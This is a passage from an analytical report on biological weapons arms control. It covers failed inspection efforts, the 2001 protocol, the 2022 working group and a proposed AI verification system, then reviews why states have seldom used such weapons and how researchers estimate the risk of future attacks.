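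Meanwhile, Britain and the United States were trying inspection in practice. In January 1991, after Vladimir Pasechnik's defection, a joint team visited four Biopreparat institutes. Ken Alibek, who helped receive the visitors, later described how a steel test chamber with dented walls made them suspicious. Their hosts said workmen had made the dents while fitting a door. That December, Alibek joined a Soviet team that toured American sites. He saw no sign of a weapons programme there, but recalled that his superiors wanted a report that there was one.

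In September 1992, after Boris Yeltsin's admission, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a statement in Moscow that allowed each to visit the others' sites, beginning with civilian ones. Western teams went to several Russian plants and institutes in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then visited three American sites and a British drug factory. One of their choices was a Pfizer plant near Terre Haute, Indiana, which the Army had built to fill anthrax bombs during the Second World War.

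The visits stopped before anyone reached a military laboratory. Russia wanted equal access to Western military sites, including some in other countries, and resisted questions about its past work. The three governments could not agree on rules, and the talks faded out in the mid-1990s. The visitors had learned much about Biopreparat, but they could not demand documents or return when an answer did not satisfy them. United Nations inspectors in Iraq could do both, and they still needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had had a biological weapons programme.

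### The protocol of 2001

In 1994 the members set up a group to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty. Talks began in January 1995 under rules that required consensus. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, thought the delegations would not settle their remaining differences by themselves, and in March he issued a compromise text of about 210 pages.

Tóth's text would have created an international organisation with its own inspectors. Each member would have had to declare its defence programme, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain other sites. The organisation would have picked some declared sites at random for short visits, with about two weeks' notice, and the host government would have decided how much the visitors could see. Members could also have asked for clarification of a doubtful declaration. If one state accused another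 of a breach, inspectors could have investigated the suspect site with the approval of a majority of the organisation's executive council. A separate chapter provided for more scientific cooperation with poorer countries.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not accept the text, however it was amended. The government's main argument was that the protocol would not catch cheats, who could keep illegal work away from declared sites or clean up before a visit. It also thought that visits would expose American defence research and companies' trade secrets. Finally, it feared that the chapter on cooperation would weaken export controls, particularly those of the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate restrictions on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons.

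Britain and other European governments had been ready to accept the compromise. Supporters replied that inspections do not need to be perfect to be useful, because a government that must file declarations and might receive visitors has to work harder to hide a weapons programme and is more likely to make a mistake. They pointed out that the host's control over access already protected trade secrets, and that American negotiators had themselves pressed for weaker inspections. Practice visits in Britain and elsewhere had suggested that companies could show inspectors a plant without revealing their secrets.

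The American complaints that the protocol was too weak and too intrusive could both be true. A cheat with two weeks' notice can hide a small weapons laboratory, while an honest company with nothing to hide from arms inspectors may still reveal something to a competitor. Inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the protocol would have given, yet they walked through Al Hakam without proving what it was, which supports the American doubt about random visits. They eventually exposed the programme, however, which supports the protocol's defenders. The United States proposed nothing stronger than the protocol.

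In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American defence projects. In one, the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Critics suspected that the government had rejected the protocol partly to keep such work hidden. Officials said the projects were defensive and legal.

Other countries' demands also hindered the talks. Russia wanted lists of agents and permitted quantities, which other delegations thought would undermine the Convention's ban on anything without a peaceful purpose. Iran and several other states wanted export controls loosened. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who was in Geneva for the last stages of the talks, has recalled that wide differences remained on many fundamental issues. The talks might have failed anyway, but the American decision ended them while most delegations still wanted to continue. In December 2001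 the United States also tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year.

The members then held annual meetings on subjects such as laboratory safety and national laws but negotiated nothing binding. Bonnie Denise Jenkins, when she was the American under-secretary of state for arms control, said that efforts to strengthen the Convention had been "treading water" for two decades (The Express Tribune, *US issues biological weapons danger warning at UN meeting*).

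### Investigating an attack

The United Nations can investigate an alleged attack even though nobody can routinely inspect laboratories. Under a procedure set up in 1987, any member state can report a suspected use of chemical or biological weapons to the Secretary-General, who can send experts without a Security Council vote, so no permanent member can veto an inquiry. The United Nations keeps lists of experts and laboratories that governments have offered for these investigations.

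The Secretary-General has used this power for chemical weapons, most notably in Syria in 2013, when the team confirmed a sarin attack near Damascus, but never for a biological attack. The experts still need the consent of the country they want to enter. In the early 1980s a United Nations team could not get into Laos or Cambodia to investigate the yellow rain allegations and reached no firm conclusion.

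The power also covers only the use of biological weapons, so it would not have helped with Sergiyev Posad or with most of Russia's allegations about Ukraine, which were that laboratories were developing weapons. At the Convention's meetings in 2025, some delegations insisted that nobody should interfere with the procedure until a verification system was working.

### The working group of 2022

The members returned to verification at their review conference in December 2022. They created a working group to meet for sixty days over four years on seven subjects, including compliance, scientific developments and technical cooperation. They also promised to set up two permanent bodies, one to advise on new science and one to help poorer countries use biology for peaceful purposes. The working group decides by consensus, so any delegation can block its report.

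Rather than create a system of inspections, the group's draft report would set up another working group to study compliance and verification, meeting for twenty days a year at a cost of about $600,000. CBW Events expects substantive negotiations only after that group has reported to the review conference due in 2032, and thinks any new organisation would be at least a decade away even if negotiations began now. A state that began a secret programme today would therefore face no routine inspections for many years, even if the working group succeeded.

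In December 2024 most delegations wanted a special conference to set up the two permanent bodies early, but Russia blocked the plan by objecting that it fell outside the working group's mandate. The group then missed its target of finishing in 2025, the year of the Convention's fiftieth anniversary. Russia also reduced the annual meetings of 2023, 2024 and 2025 to formalities by refusing to accept the rules on how observers, such as campaign groups and scientific bodies, could take part.

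By February 2026 there was a clear consensus that the 2027 review conference should set up the study group on verification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes two remaining disagreements. Some delegations held that only legally binding measures could verify anything, while others wanted to consider voluntary ones as well. The United States wanted the group to consider only Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many delegations objected, some because they wanted to check whether rich countries were keeping their promise to share technology.

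### President Trump's proposal

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the idea to the COVID-19 pandemic, which he blamed on reckless experiments abroad. The announcement surprised diplomats because the United States had opposed or avoided negotiations on verification since 2001.

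The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) welcomed a head of state's attention to biological weapons. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) advised the Convention's members to spend less time analysing the proposal's details and more on using the political opening. The White House published no plan for the proposal, and the United States submitted no paper on it to the working group that December.

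American officials did hold a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under-secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and investigate outbreaks. He said AI might eventually support verification too, but did not mention it in his closing remarks on verification. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) concludes that Trump had no concrete system in mind, and reports that the speakers avoided an audience member's questions about how such a system would work and why anyone would trust it.

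The idea behind the proposal is sensible because software could compare thousands of declarations, scientific papers and trade records in many languages, which the support unit's four staff could never do. The Georgetown Security Studies Review describes this remote analysis as one of the most immediate uses, because it needs no access to laboratories. In Iraq the decisive clue was a discrepancy in trade records, and a computer search might find a similar discrepancy sooner.

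Inspectors would still have to check the results on site, as they did in Iraq. Without them, software could produce a list of suspicious sites that nobody had the right to visit. CBW Events also asks whether governments would let a shared system learn from secret intelligence that might leak, and whether they would accept its conclusions if they could not see how it had reached them. An accused state could easily reject a finding on the grounds that the reasoning was hidden. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, argued that any new approach, including one based on AI, should reinforce confidence and cooperation. Emma Ohlson of Pace University read the statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

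### What is agreed and who is blocking the rest

At the start of the working group's ninth session, held from 17 to 21 August 2026, delegates refused to confirm in public several paragraphs that they had accepted in private. Meyer, now the chair, sent them home early to think about whether they wanted to be serious. He then split them into small groups, and work sped up. The support unit calculated that by the end of the session delegates had accepted 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally.

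The agreed parts include the whole section on annual declarations and nearly all the wording on what the new verification group would discuss. Delegates also settled much of the design of the scientific advisory body, which would have a committee of up to 25 experts and report to members every year. All this is provisional, because no state has to honour its agreement to one paragraph if the report as a whole is not adopted.

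The oldest dispute is over technology transfer. Article X gives members a right to exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, but Shearer, Vahey and colleagues note that each state decides for itself what this requires. Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences, and some, including Iran, regard economic sanctions as a breach of the article. Exporting countries insist on keeping the final decision. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists this among the issues that remained deeply contested. In August India and Norway reached a partial compromise by reusing language from earlier review conferences, but one disputed clause remained open.

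Both sides have a legitimate complaint. Export licences help prevent a state from buying growth media for a weapons programme, as Iraq did. But a refused licence may also stop a hospital or vaccine factory from getting what it needs, and only the supplier judges whether the refusal was reasonable. An inspectorate might ease the dispute by giving suppliers some assurance about where their goods went, which is one reason the arguments over transfers and verification have been hard to separate.

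According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), most delegations broadly support the draft, and only Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. A week before the August meeting, their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the Convention. Iran has long objected to the substance, especially on technology and sanctions, while Russia has mostly objected to procedure. Both governments have previously complained that verification was not on the agenda, so they would find it hard to explain blocking a group that would discuss it.

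In August the United States was the only country to speak against letting donors outside the Convention's membership, such as the European Union, pay into a fund for technical cooperation. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the Union could not. The United States also opposed wording on fair representation of regions and women among the scientific advisers, and questioned references to legally binding measures. China, by contrast, says it wants a binding protocol with effective verification.

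Delegates also disagree about how far future decisions should require consensus. Supporters of the rule think states will not respect decisions they opposed. Opponents say it gives every member a veto, and the protocol's failure in 2001 is their best example. Delegates had also not settled after August whether the annual meetings could take decisions between review conferences.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned on his last working day in Geneva that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some delegates were already wondering whether to work through the Geneva Protocol instead. The Protocol bans only use, but it has no clause on technology sharing for states to dispute.

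The working group's tenth and final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, said in a video message that the Convention still lacked a permanent body to assess new science, a mechanism for cooperation and any means of verifying compliance. The members' annual meeting, scheduled for 14 to 16 December, is to set the dates of the 2027 review conference, which would have to adopt whatever the working group agrees.

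## Why states and groups have seldom used biological weapons

Although nobody inspects laboratories for biological weapons, few governments or groups have used them. The main cases compare as follows.

| Actor | Aim | Scale | Use | Known deaths | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1915–1918 | Cripple Allied transport | A few agents, mostly in neutral countries | Infected horses and mules | No people | Defeat |
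| Japan, 1932–1945 | Weapons for war with the Soviet Union and China | 10,045 staff in 1939 | Attacks on Chinese cities and countryside | At least several hundred, perhaps tens of thousands; also about 3,000 prisoners | Defeat |
| Polish underground, from 1940 | Harm the German occupiers | Secret cells | Poisons and bacteria | 149 claimed, poisons included | Occupation ended |
| Britain, 1940–1950s | Retaliation | Laboratory and field trials | None | None | Poor test results, nuclear weapons |
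| United States, 1942–1969 | Retaliation, later also limited war | Seven agents made into weapons | None in war | None proven | Nixon renounced the weapons |
| Soviet Union, 1928–1992 | Unclear; probably war in Europe or with China | Up to 65,000 staff | None confirmed | At least 66, in the 1979 leak | Yeltsin ordered closure, which the United States doubts was complete |
| Iraq, 1970s–1991 | Last reprisal | 157 bombs, 25 warheads | None in war | None from the weapons | Defeat and UN inspections |
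| Rhodesia, 1970s | Kill guerrillas | A handful of people | Mostly chemical poisons; cholera alleged | No reliable count | End of the war |
| South Africa, 1981–1990s | Kill opponents of apartheid | Front companies | Poisons; cholera alleged | None confirmed from disease | End of apartheid |
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | Win a county election | One small laboratory | Salmonella in ten restaurants | None; 751 ill | Leaders gave up the contest |
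| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995 | Mass death | About 10,000 members, few of them involved | Dozens of releases | None | Police raids |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Disputed; perhaps to save a vaccine programme | Probably one scientist | At least five letters | 5 | Sender stopped |

Other governments had offensive programmes but never used biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list Canada, France and Hungary, and they count 18 uses or possible uses by states between 1915 and 2000. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, report that most programmes had fewer than a hundred staff and never produced an effective weapon. They put the peak number of active programmes at ten, in the late 1970s, whereas an earlier count put it at eight, in 1990.

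Governments have also suspected many programmes that did not exist. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative essay collection by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, cites a study of 44 countries that had come under suspicion since 1915. Eighteen of them probably never had a programme, and three only considered one.

### Little military value

Cross and Carus argue that biological warfare has been rare mainly because it has little military value. Disease takes days to disable a soldier, its effects are hard to predict, and it may strike the attacker's own side. Japan's campaign of 1942, in which thousands of its own soldiers apparently fell ill, supports this explanation. Britain lost interest without any such disaster. According to *The New Killer Pathogens* (Charlet, 2018), disappointing tests and doubts about the weapons as a deterrent helped persuade the British to stop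 offensive work in the late 1950s.

Redlich's *Down with the Sickness* describes another failure, in the 1948 Arab-Israeli war. With David Ben-Gurion's approval, a scientific unit of the new Israeli army tried to spread typhoid among the opposing armies through their water. The attempt caused no widespread outbreak and hardly affected the fighting.

Cross and Carus's argument is partly circular, because they cite the rarity of attacks as evidence that the weapons have little value and then use that low value to explain why attacks are rare. Better evidence comes from the judgement of people who had the weapons. The Japanese general staff lost confidence in them after 1942, and in 1969 the American Joint Chiefs gave up their biological weapons with little resistance while fighting to keep chemical ones.

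The Soviet Union is an exception, because it enlarged its programme just after the United States had closed its own. Cross and Carus answer that scientific advisers often promoted such programmes with only a vague idea of their military use. They name Frederick Banting in Canada, Ishii Shiro in Japan and Wouter Basson in South Africa, and Yuri Ovchinnikov's lobbying in Moscow is a similar case. Cross and Carus also note that the evidence of a Soviet plan for using the weapons in battle is so thin that there may never have been one. Lobbying by scientists could explain why the Soviet Union built weapons it did not need.

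### Law and moral revulsion

Michelle Bentley, a professor of international relations at Royal Holloway, University of London, thinks that a taboo explains much of the restraint that others attribute to military calculation. In *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (2023), she argues that people find deliberate disease disgusting in a way that bullets are not, because it works invisibly inside the body and the victim cannot run away from it, and that governments therefore treat its use as wrong in itself. She quotes James Leonard, an American ambassador to the United Nations, who said that the point of the Biological Weapons Convention was to get a norm "on the books".

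The German army's chief medical officer showed revulsion at biological weapons in 1916 when he refused to drop plague on English ports. The secrecy of most programmes is further evidence of this revulsion, since governments would have had less reason to hide a weapon that nobody minded. According to Cross and Carus, only the United States and Egypt ever admitted to having biological weapons while their programmes were running.

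Ishii is the clearest counterexample, since he took the Geneva Protocol as a sign that the weapons must be worth having. The Convention did not end the programmes, whose number peaked after it took effect. Manheim and Lewis nonetheless see a clear trend away from biological weapons among large states since then, and Bentley points out that the exposure of the Soviet programme did not lead the United States to restart its own. This shows that the ban could survive a very large breach, although by then the Americans had little wish to return to the weapons.

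Cross and Carus think that governments found the ban on biological weapons easy to accept because they gave up little by doing so. Comparing biological with chemical weapons is one way to test this. The Geneva Protocol also forbade chemical weapons, and many people find them repulsive, yet Italy, Japan, Iraq and Syria all used them. Gas acts faster than germs and does not multiply. Bentley warns against assuming that the two taboos are the same, and argues that contagion makes disease especially repellent. But most of the agents that armies prepared for use were not contagious, so revulsion alone does not easily explain why armies used gas so much more often than germs.

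### The difficulty of the work

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of the American and Soviet programmes, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that a government can collect the right information and experts and still fail to make a weapon. Much of what the veterans knew was tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practising and working with others and cannot get from written instructions. Kathleen Vogel, her frequent collaborator, has also argued that technology spreads less easily than policymakers assume, because its use depends on the people and institutions around it.

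Her later essay in Bertherat and colleagues' collection gives examples. Experienced virologists at Vector, a Soviet institute, took five years to reproduce a process for making a smallpox weapon, even with help from the scientists who had designed it. Veterans of the American programme thought they had needed about twenty years to learn how to work with their agents. The United States spent an estimated $700 million over 27 years and never had a missile that could deliver the agents.

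Secrecy made biological weapons harder to develop, because managers who feared exposure kept their scientists from talking to one another. Aum Shinrikyo had this problem in an extreme form and is the best evidence for this argument. The Rajneeshees are a counterexample, since they made hundreds of people ill with a small laboratory and a common germ. The anthrax letters support the view that practical experience matters if Bruce Ivins sent them, because he had worked with anthrax for two decades.

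Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, discuss Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book on the subject. One reviewer, the political scientist Jacques Hymans, praises the book but complains that it never defines success. He points out that South Africa's programme, which the book treats as a failure, did its main job of supplying assassins. He is also troubled by the Sverdlovsk leak, which killed dozens of people while Soviet scientists were still struggling to make a proper battlefield weapon.

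Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was as badly organised as the book describes. He suggests that its size and disorder may have helped scientists avoid interference from Moscow, while those in Iraq's small programme could not escape Saddam Hussein's circle. If so, bad organisation is a less reliable barrier to developing biological weapons than it seems.

Technical difficulty explains why some programmes failed better than it explains why states with working weapons did not use them. The United States had such weapons, and Iraq had filled bombs and warheads with biological agents by January 1991, but neither used them.

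### Fear of reprisal

Iraq, which did not use its biological weapons in 1991, is the usual example of successful deterrence, though Saddam seems to have been saving them for a last reprisal. His orders to his commanders look very much like a "close call", although Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019) finds no sign of one since the Second World War.

According to SSPC's *State Actors and Germ Warfare*, attackers since 1945 have used biological weapons only against unprotected people who could not retaliate. These included guerrillas in Rhodesia and opponents of apartheid, and Japan's Chinese victims before 1945 were similarly defenceless. The Polish underground's attacks do not fit this pattern, because they targeted an occupying army that punished resistance with mass killing.

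The Rajneeshees and the sender of the anthrax letters attacked people in the most powerful country in the world, presumably expecting that nobody would identify them. Deterrence is therefore weakest against attackers who can pass off an attack as a natural outbreak or avoid being traced.

### Lack of motive

Disease would not serve the aims of most governments and armed groups well. Syria's government killed civilians with gas during the civil war, and Redlich doubts that biological weapons would have given it anything more. Gas was cheaper and easier to aim, while an epidemic might have reached Syrian troops and their allies. Philip Egert, another contributor to Eden and colleagues' roundtable, makes a similar point about terrorists, asking why the Islamic State would spend years on a weapon that might never work when explosives would bring immediate destruction and publicity.

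Small Wars Journal (2025) attributes Rhodesia's decision to try poison to a severe shortage of men and resources, and calls the programme "amateurish". The Rhodesians relied mainly on commercially available poisons, according to a book review from the National Defense University.

Aum Shinrikyo is an exception, because it wanted to kill on a vast scale and kept trying for five years. Analysts disagree about how many groups might want the same. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, writing in Bertherat and colleagues' collection, quote an estimate that the world once had 3,000 named apocalyptic groups, and assume that some would readily cause a global catastrophe if they could. Cross and Carus report that exhaustive searches for groups likely to pursue a pandemic have found none. Both could be right, since most people who expect the end of the world do not try to cause it.

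### Attacks that nobody noticed

The table may undercount attacks because it includes only those that somebody discovered. The Rajneeshees' poisoning passed as a natural outbreak until their leaders quarrelled. Redlich thinks it highly plausible that small attacks happen regularly in places where health authorities cannot detect them. Cross and Carus believe that covert use by states has usually gone unnoticed, and that most known cases came to light only through disclosures years later.

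Any attacks missing from the record were probably small. A large campaign needs many people, and some of them eventually talk, defect or leave papers behind, as happened in Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. The possibility of undetected attacks matters most for the argument that biological weapons have little value. If security services have killed people with toxins and never been caught, the weapons were useful to them, even if they would be of little use to an army. Nobody knows how many such killings there have been, so the total is uncertain, but that uncertainty is not evidence of many hidden attacks.

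### Why biological warfare might return

Yassif, Korol and Kane argue that states could become more tempted by biological weapons as relations between the United States, China and Russia worsen. A government that does not know what a rival's laboratories are doing may suspect them of weapons work and start its own programme, as several European governments did between the world wars. *Biological Warfare*, an older American military article by Randall Larsen and Robert Kadlec, also warned that the worst period might come in the twenty-first century.

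A war between great powers would strain every restraint on using biological weapons. Threats of punishment no longer deter a government once it expects to be destroyed anyway, and Saddam Hussein planned to use his weapons in that situation.

Governments might also choose biological weapons for attacks they could deny. Cross and Carus, who think a biological arms race highly unlikely, make an exception for assassination and other small operations. They cite Russia's poisoning of its opponents as a sign that some leaders value such methods. But the poisons in the best-known recent cases were chemical, so these cases are evidence that some leaders are willing to poison people, not that they prefer germs or toxins.

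The necessary skills may be spreading too. In 2018 Charlet cited a scientist's estimate that a gene-editing task that had once taken eighteen months and about $20,000 now took three weeks and about $3,000. She doubted that this would change the minds of major powers, which could already get weapons cheaper than nuclear ones, but thought it might tempt small or isolated states. She stressed that editing genes is only one part of making a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to fears about artificial intelligence on similar grounds, arguing that chatbots supply information but not laboratory experience.

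Syria's government broke the ban on chemical weapons and survived for years. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and attacked civilians with chemical weapons again in 2017 and 2018. Other leaders might conclude that the ban on biological weapons is no firmer, but so far Syria's attacks do not seem to have weakened it. Redlich found no evidence that Syria used biological weapons during the war, and no secret biological programme had come to light after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government by the time he wrote.

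Commentators differ on whether the COVID-19 pandemic made biological attacks more likely. Yassif and her colleagues worry that it showed potential attackers what a disease can do to an enemy's economy. John Bolton, a former American national security adviser, called it "a roadmap" for people who have biological weapons or want them. In March 2020 the FBI warned that white supremacists were urging followers to infect Jewish people and police officers. But Bentley thinks the pandemic strengthened the taboo against biological weapons by making the horror of deliberately spread disease easier to imagine.

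### Why it might not

Cross and Carus make the fullest recent case that states are unlikely to return to biological weapons. They count only Russia and North Korea as suspected of running offensive programmes today, and say the total would be historically low even if Iran and China were added. Years of Russian accusations against the United States have not led any other country to start a programme. A biological arsenal is also hard to use as a deterrent, because its owner would have to announce that it was breaking the Convention.

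One argument is that arms races have usually involved weapons that rivals could see and count, such as battleships and missiles. Large biological programmes have mostly relied on factories that could start production in a war, so a government cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind. This removes one reason to compete, although a nervous government could also overestimate a rival whose strength it cannot measure.

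Their low count of suspected programmes may mean that there are fewer programmes or that they are better hidden. The same article says that intelligence agencies are largely incapable of detecting small covert programmes, and that American intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet one. The argument about military usefulness does not depend on the count and is the stronger part of their case.

### Four possible futures

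Existing restraints do least to prevent future covert attacks on a small scale. Such attacks need fewer skills than a military programme, and an attacker who expects to stay hidden has less reason to fear punishment or disgrace. The main restraint is that there are simpler ways to kill someone. Most of the known cases since 1945 have been small and covert, including the poisonings by Rhodesia and South Africa, the Rajneeshees' attack and the anthrax letters.

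Sabotaging crops or livestock would avoid some of the horror of infecting people, which was one reason German officers chose to infect animals in the First World War. Today the aim would more likely be economic damage than crippling an army's transport animals. Cross and Carus think a state could attempt this while denying responsibility. Since 1945 governments have faced several accusations of attacking crops or livestock, but nobody has proved one. Trade gives many states a reason to hold back, because a plant or animal disease can spread to their own farms or ruin their suppliers.

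Several restraints on battlefield use reinforce one another. Commanders have weapons that act faster, a biological attack might sicken the attacker's own troops, and a nuclear-armed enemy might retaliate. According to Cross and Carus, only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have developed the ability to attack large areas with biological weapons. The most worrying exception to these restraints is a government that believes it is about to be destroyed.

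A deliberate pandemic would make little sense for almost any state because a highly contagious and lethal disease would reach the attacker's own citizens and leaders, as the philosophers Emma Curran and Nir Eyal explain in Bertherat and colleagues' collection. Rival governments know this, so they would not believe a threat to release the disease and would not need to match the weapon with one of their own. Curran and Eyal propose telling governments this, because the reasoning works best when each government knows that the others have understood it.

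They acknowledge some exceptions. A state that had secretly vaccinated its population might think itself safe, although a vaccine that saved 97 per cent of people would still leave 3 per cent to die. A government facing genocide might accept even those deaths. Their argument also implies, uncomfortably, that a nearly perfect vaccine would remove part of the reason not to attack.

The argument also depends on the attacker wanting its own people to live. Asahara Shoko expected only his followers to survive, so the prospect of a worldwide epidemic would not have deterred him. Yassif, Korol and Kane therefore recommend keeping materials and expertise away from groups like his, but persuading states that the drawbacks of a programme would outweigh its benefits. They also warn that a state could accidentally cause a pandemic if a contagious agent escaped from a weapons laboratory.

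## How likely future biological attacks are

Motives and restraints can suggest which kinds of attack are more likely, but not how often attacks will happen. Researchers have tried to estimate how often by counting past attacks, extrapolating from the casualties of wars and terrorism, and asking experts. Their estimates range from about a one in ten chance each year that a state will use biological weapons to about a one in a million chance that an attack will lead to human extinction.

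### Counting past attacks

The simplest estimate uses how often such attacks have happened before. Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons by states in the 85 years from 1915 to 2000, which gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of biological warfare each year. They then used their judgement to halve the figure, because most of the cases happened before the Biological Weapons Convention, many of them during great-power wars, and the states responsible no longer have programmes.

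Dividing attacks by years also treats attacks as evenly spaced. Japan attacked several Chinese cities between 1940 and 1942, which added more to the number of attacks than to the number of years with an attack. Because of such clusters, the chance of an attack in any given year is lower than the average suggests.

No state is publicly confirmed to have used biological weapons from 2001 to 2026. Use here means the deliberate release of a disease agent or toxin against a population, an army, or their animals or crops. This excludes attacks by terrorists and criminals, laboratory accidents, unproven accusations, and the poisoning of individual opponents, which is closer to assassination than to warfare.

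If the true rate were 10 per cent a year, the chance of 26 years in a row without an attack would be 0.9 to the power of 26, or about 6 per cent. At 20 per cent a year, it would be about 0.3 per cent. The unadjusted rate of 20 per cent therefore almost certainly does not describe the present. The halved rate of 10 per cent also looks too high, though a 6 per cent chance is not small enough to rule it out.

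The test is somewhat unfair to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, because their 18 cases included possible uses, which the count of years without an attack since 2001 excludes. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for events with little or no record gives a lower figure. It adds one imaginary year with an attack and one without, so 26 years without an attack become one attack in 28 years, or just under 4 per cent a year. But this calculation ignores everything before 2001. An annual rate between 4 and 10 per cent is a fair estimate from both periods, provided that no great-power war breaks out.

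Any hidden attacks would make the true rate higher, and Manheim and Lewis think it nearly certain that some events involving biological weapons will never become known. Even accidents often go unnoticed. Manheim and Lewis compiled 71 accidental or deliberate exposures to dangerous microbes between 1975 and 2016, of which an earlier search of the medical literature had found only three.

Terrorists and criminals attempt biological attacks far more often than states do, but with much less effect. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a 2015 risk analysis that listed 24 biocrimes from 1990 to 2015 and 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, about one a year of each. Many were hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody. The biocrimes killed one person, and the only terrorist incident that killed anyone was the anthrax letters, which killed five. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one incident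 a year with one to ten deaths, although the 66 listed incidents averaged fewer than one death for every ten incidents.

They also estimate a 1 per cent chance each year of a biological attack in war that kills thousands or tens of thousands of people. Very little evidence supports this figure. One of its two examples is the regional outbreak in China, which killed an estimated 30,000 people. The other is an anthrax epidemic with more than 17,000 human cases. Nobody has confirmed that the epidemic was deliberate, and most people who catch anthrax through the skin survive. Recent history cannot test the estimate either, because at a rate of 1 per cent a year there would be a 77 per cent chance of no such attack in 26 years.

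### Extrapolating to extinction

No biological attack has killed millions of people, so researchers cannot estimate how likely such attacks are by counting past ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie instead extrapolate from smaller events. Earlier researchers had found that the casualties of wars and terrorist attacks follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, the factor is about three. The chance that an attack kills at least a given number of people is that number raised to the power −0.5, so attacks that kill at least a thousand people are about thirty times rarer than those that kill at least one.

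Millett and Snyder-Beattie apply the formula to an attack that kills five billion people. Five billion to the power −0.5 is one divided by the square root of five billion, or about 0.000014. They assume one attack a year and guess that one in ten attacks on this scale would eventually lead to extinction because society would break down. Multiplying the three numbers gives an extinction risk of about 1.4 in a million each year.

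They make a similar calculation for war, using 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. Here the power is −0.41, so about one war in ten thousand would kill more than five billion people. They assume that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would cause a tenth of such catastrophes, and that a tenth of those would end in extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 0.5 in a million each year.

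These results extrapolate far beyond any past attack. The deadliest terrorist attack in history, on 11 September 2001, killed about 3,000 people, and five billion is more than a million times as many. Nobody has evidence that the pattern holds that far. The estimate is also very sensitive to the power used. A power of −0.6 instead of −0.5 would lower it about ninefold, and a power of −0.4 would raise it about ninefold.

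The formula also assumes that attacks differ only in size. Anthrax in a letter harms people who come into contact with its spores, so posting more letters would not start a pandemic. Only a contagious disease could kill billions, and its spread would depend on the disease and the response to it. Past letters and poisonings provide almost no evidence about either. The true risk could be far lower than the extrapolated estimate, because almost no attacker would want or be able to start a pandemic. It could also be higher, because a contagious disease can cause more deaths without a larger attack.

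The inputs have problems too. The formula treats every attack as killing at least one person, but only about two of the incidents listed over more than forty years killed anyone. Counting only fatal attacks would cut the estimate to about a twentieth. Millett and Snyder-Beattie illustrate the pattern with the Aum Shinrikyo attacks, which they say caused more than a thousand casualties, but nearly all of these were injuries, and the weapon was nerve gas.

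Other methods give very different estimates. Participants in a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 2 per cent for the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction before 2100. As an annual probability, that is more than a hundred times the power-law figure. A third calculation, based on the risks of laboratory research with potential pandemic viruses, gives a lower figure than the power law. The highest estimate is more than ten thousand times the lowest.

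Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their figures rough first guesses and argue that this uncertainty should not reassure anyone. They conclude that governments should give more attention to the worst attacks, because most of the expected deaths come from rare catastrophes. That conclusion follows partly from the formula, since with a power of −0.5 the largest conceivable events always dominate the expected total, however weak the evidence for them. The record of natural pandemics is a better argument for preparing against a deliberate one.

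### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some expert forecasts of biological attacks are old enough that the periods they covered have ended. In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, who chaired the United States Senate's foreign relations committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security specialists, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported that their median estimate of the chance of a major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" was 10 per cent within five years and 20 per cent within ten. The average for ten years was higher, at 32.6 per cent, because some respondents were very pessimistic. Four of the 79 who answered that question put the chance at 97 per cent or more.

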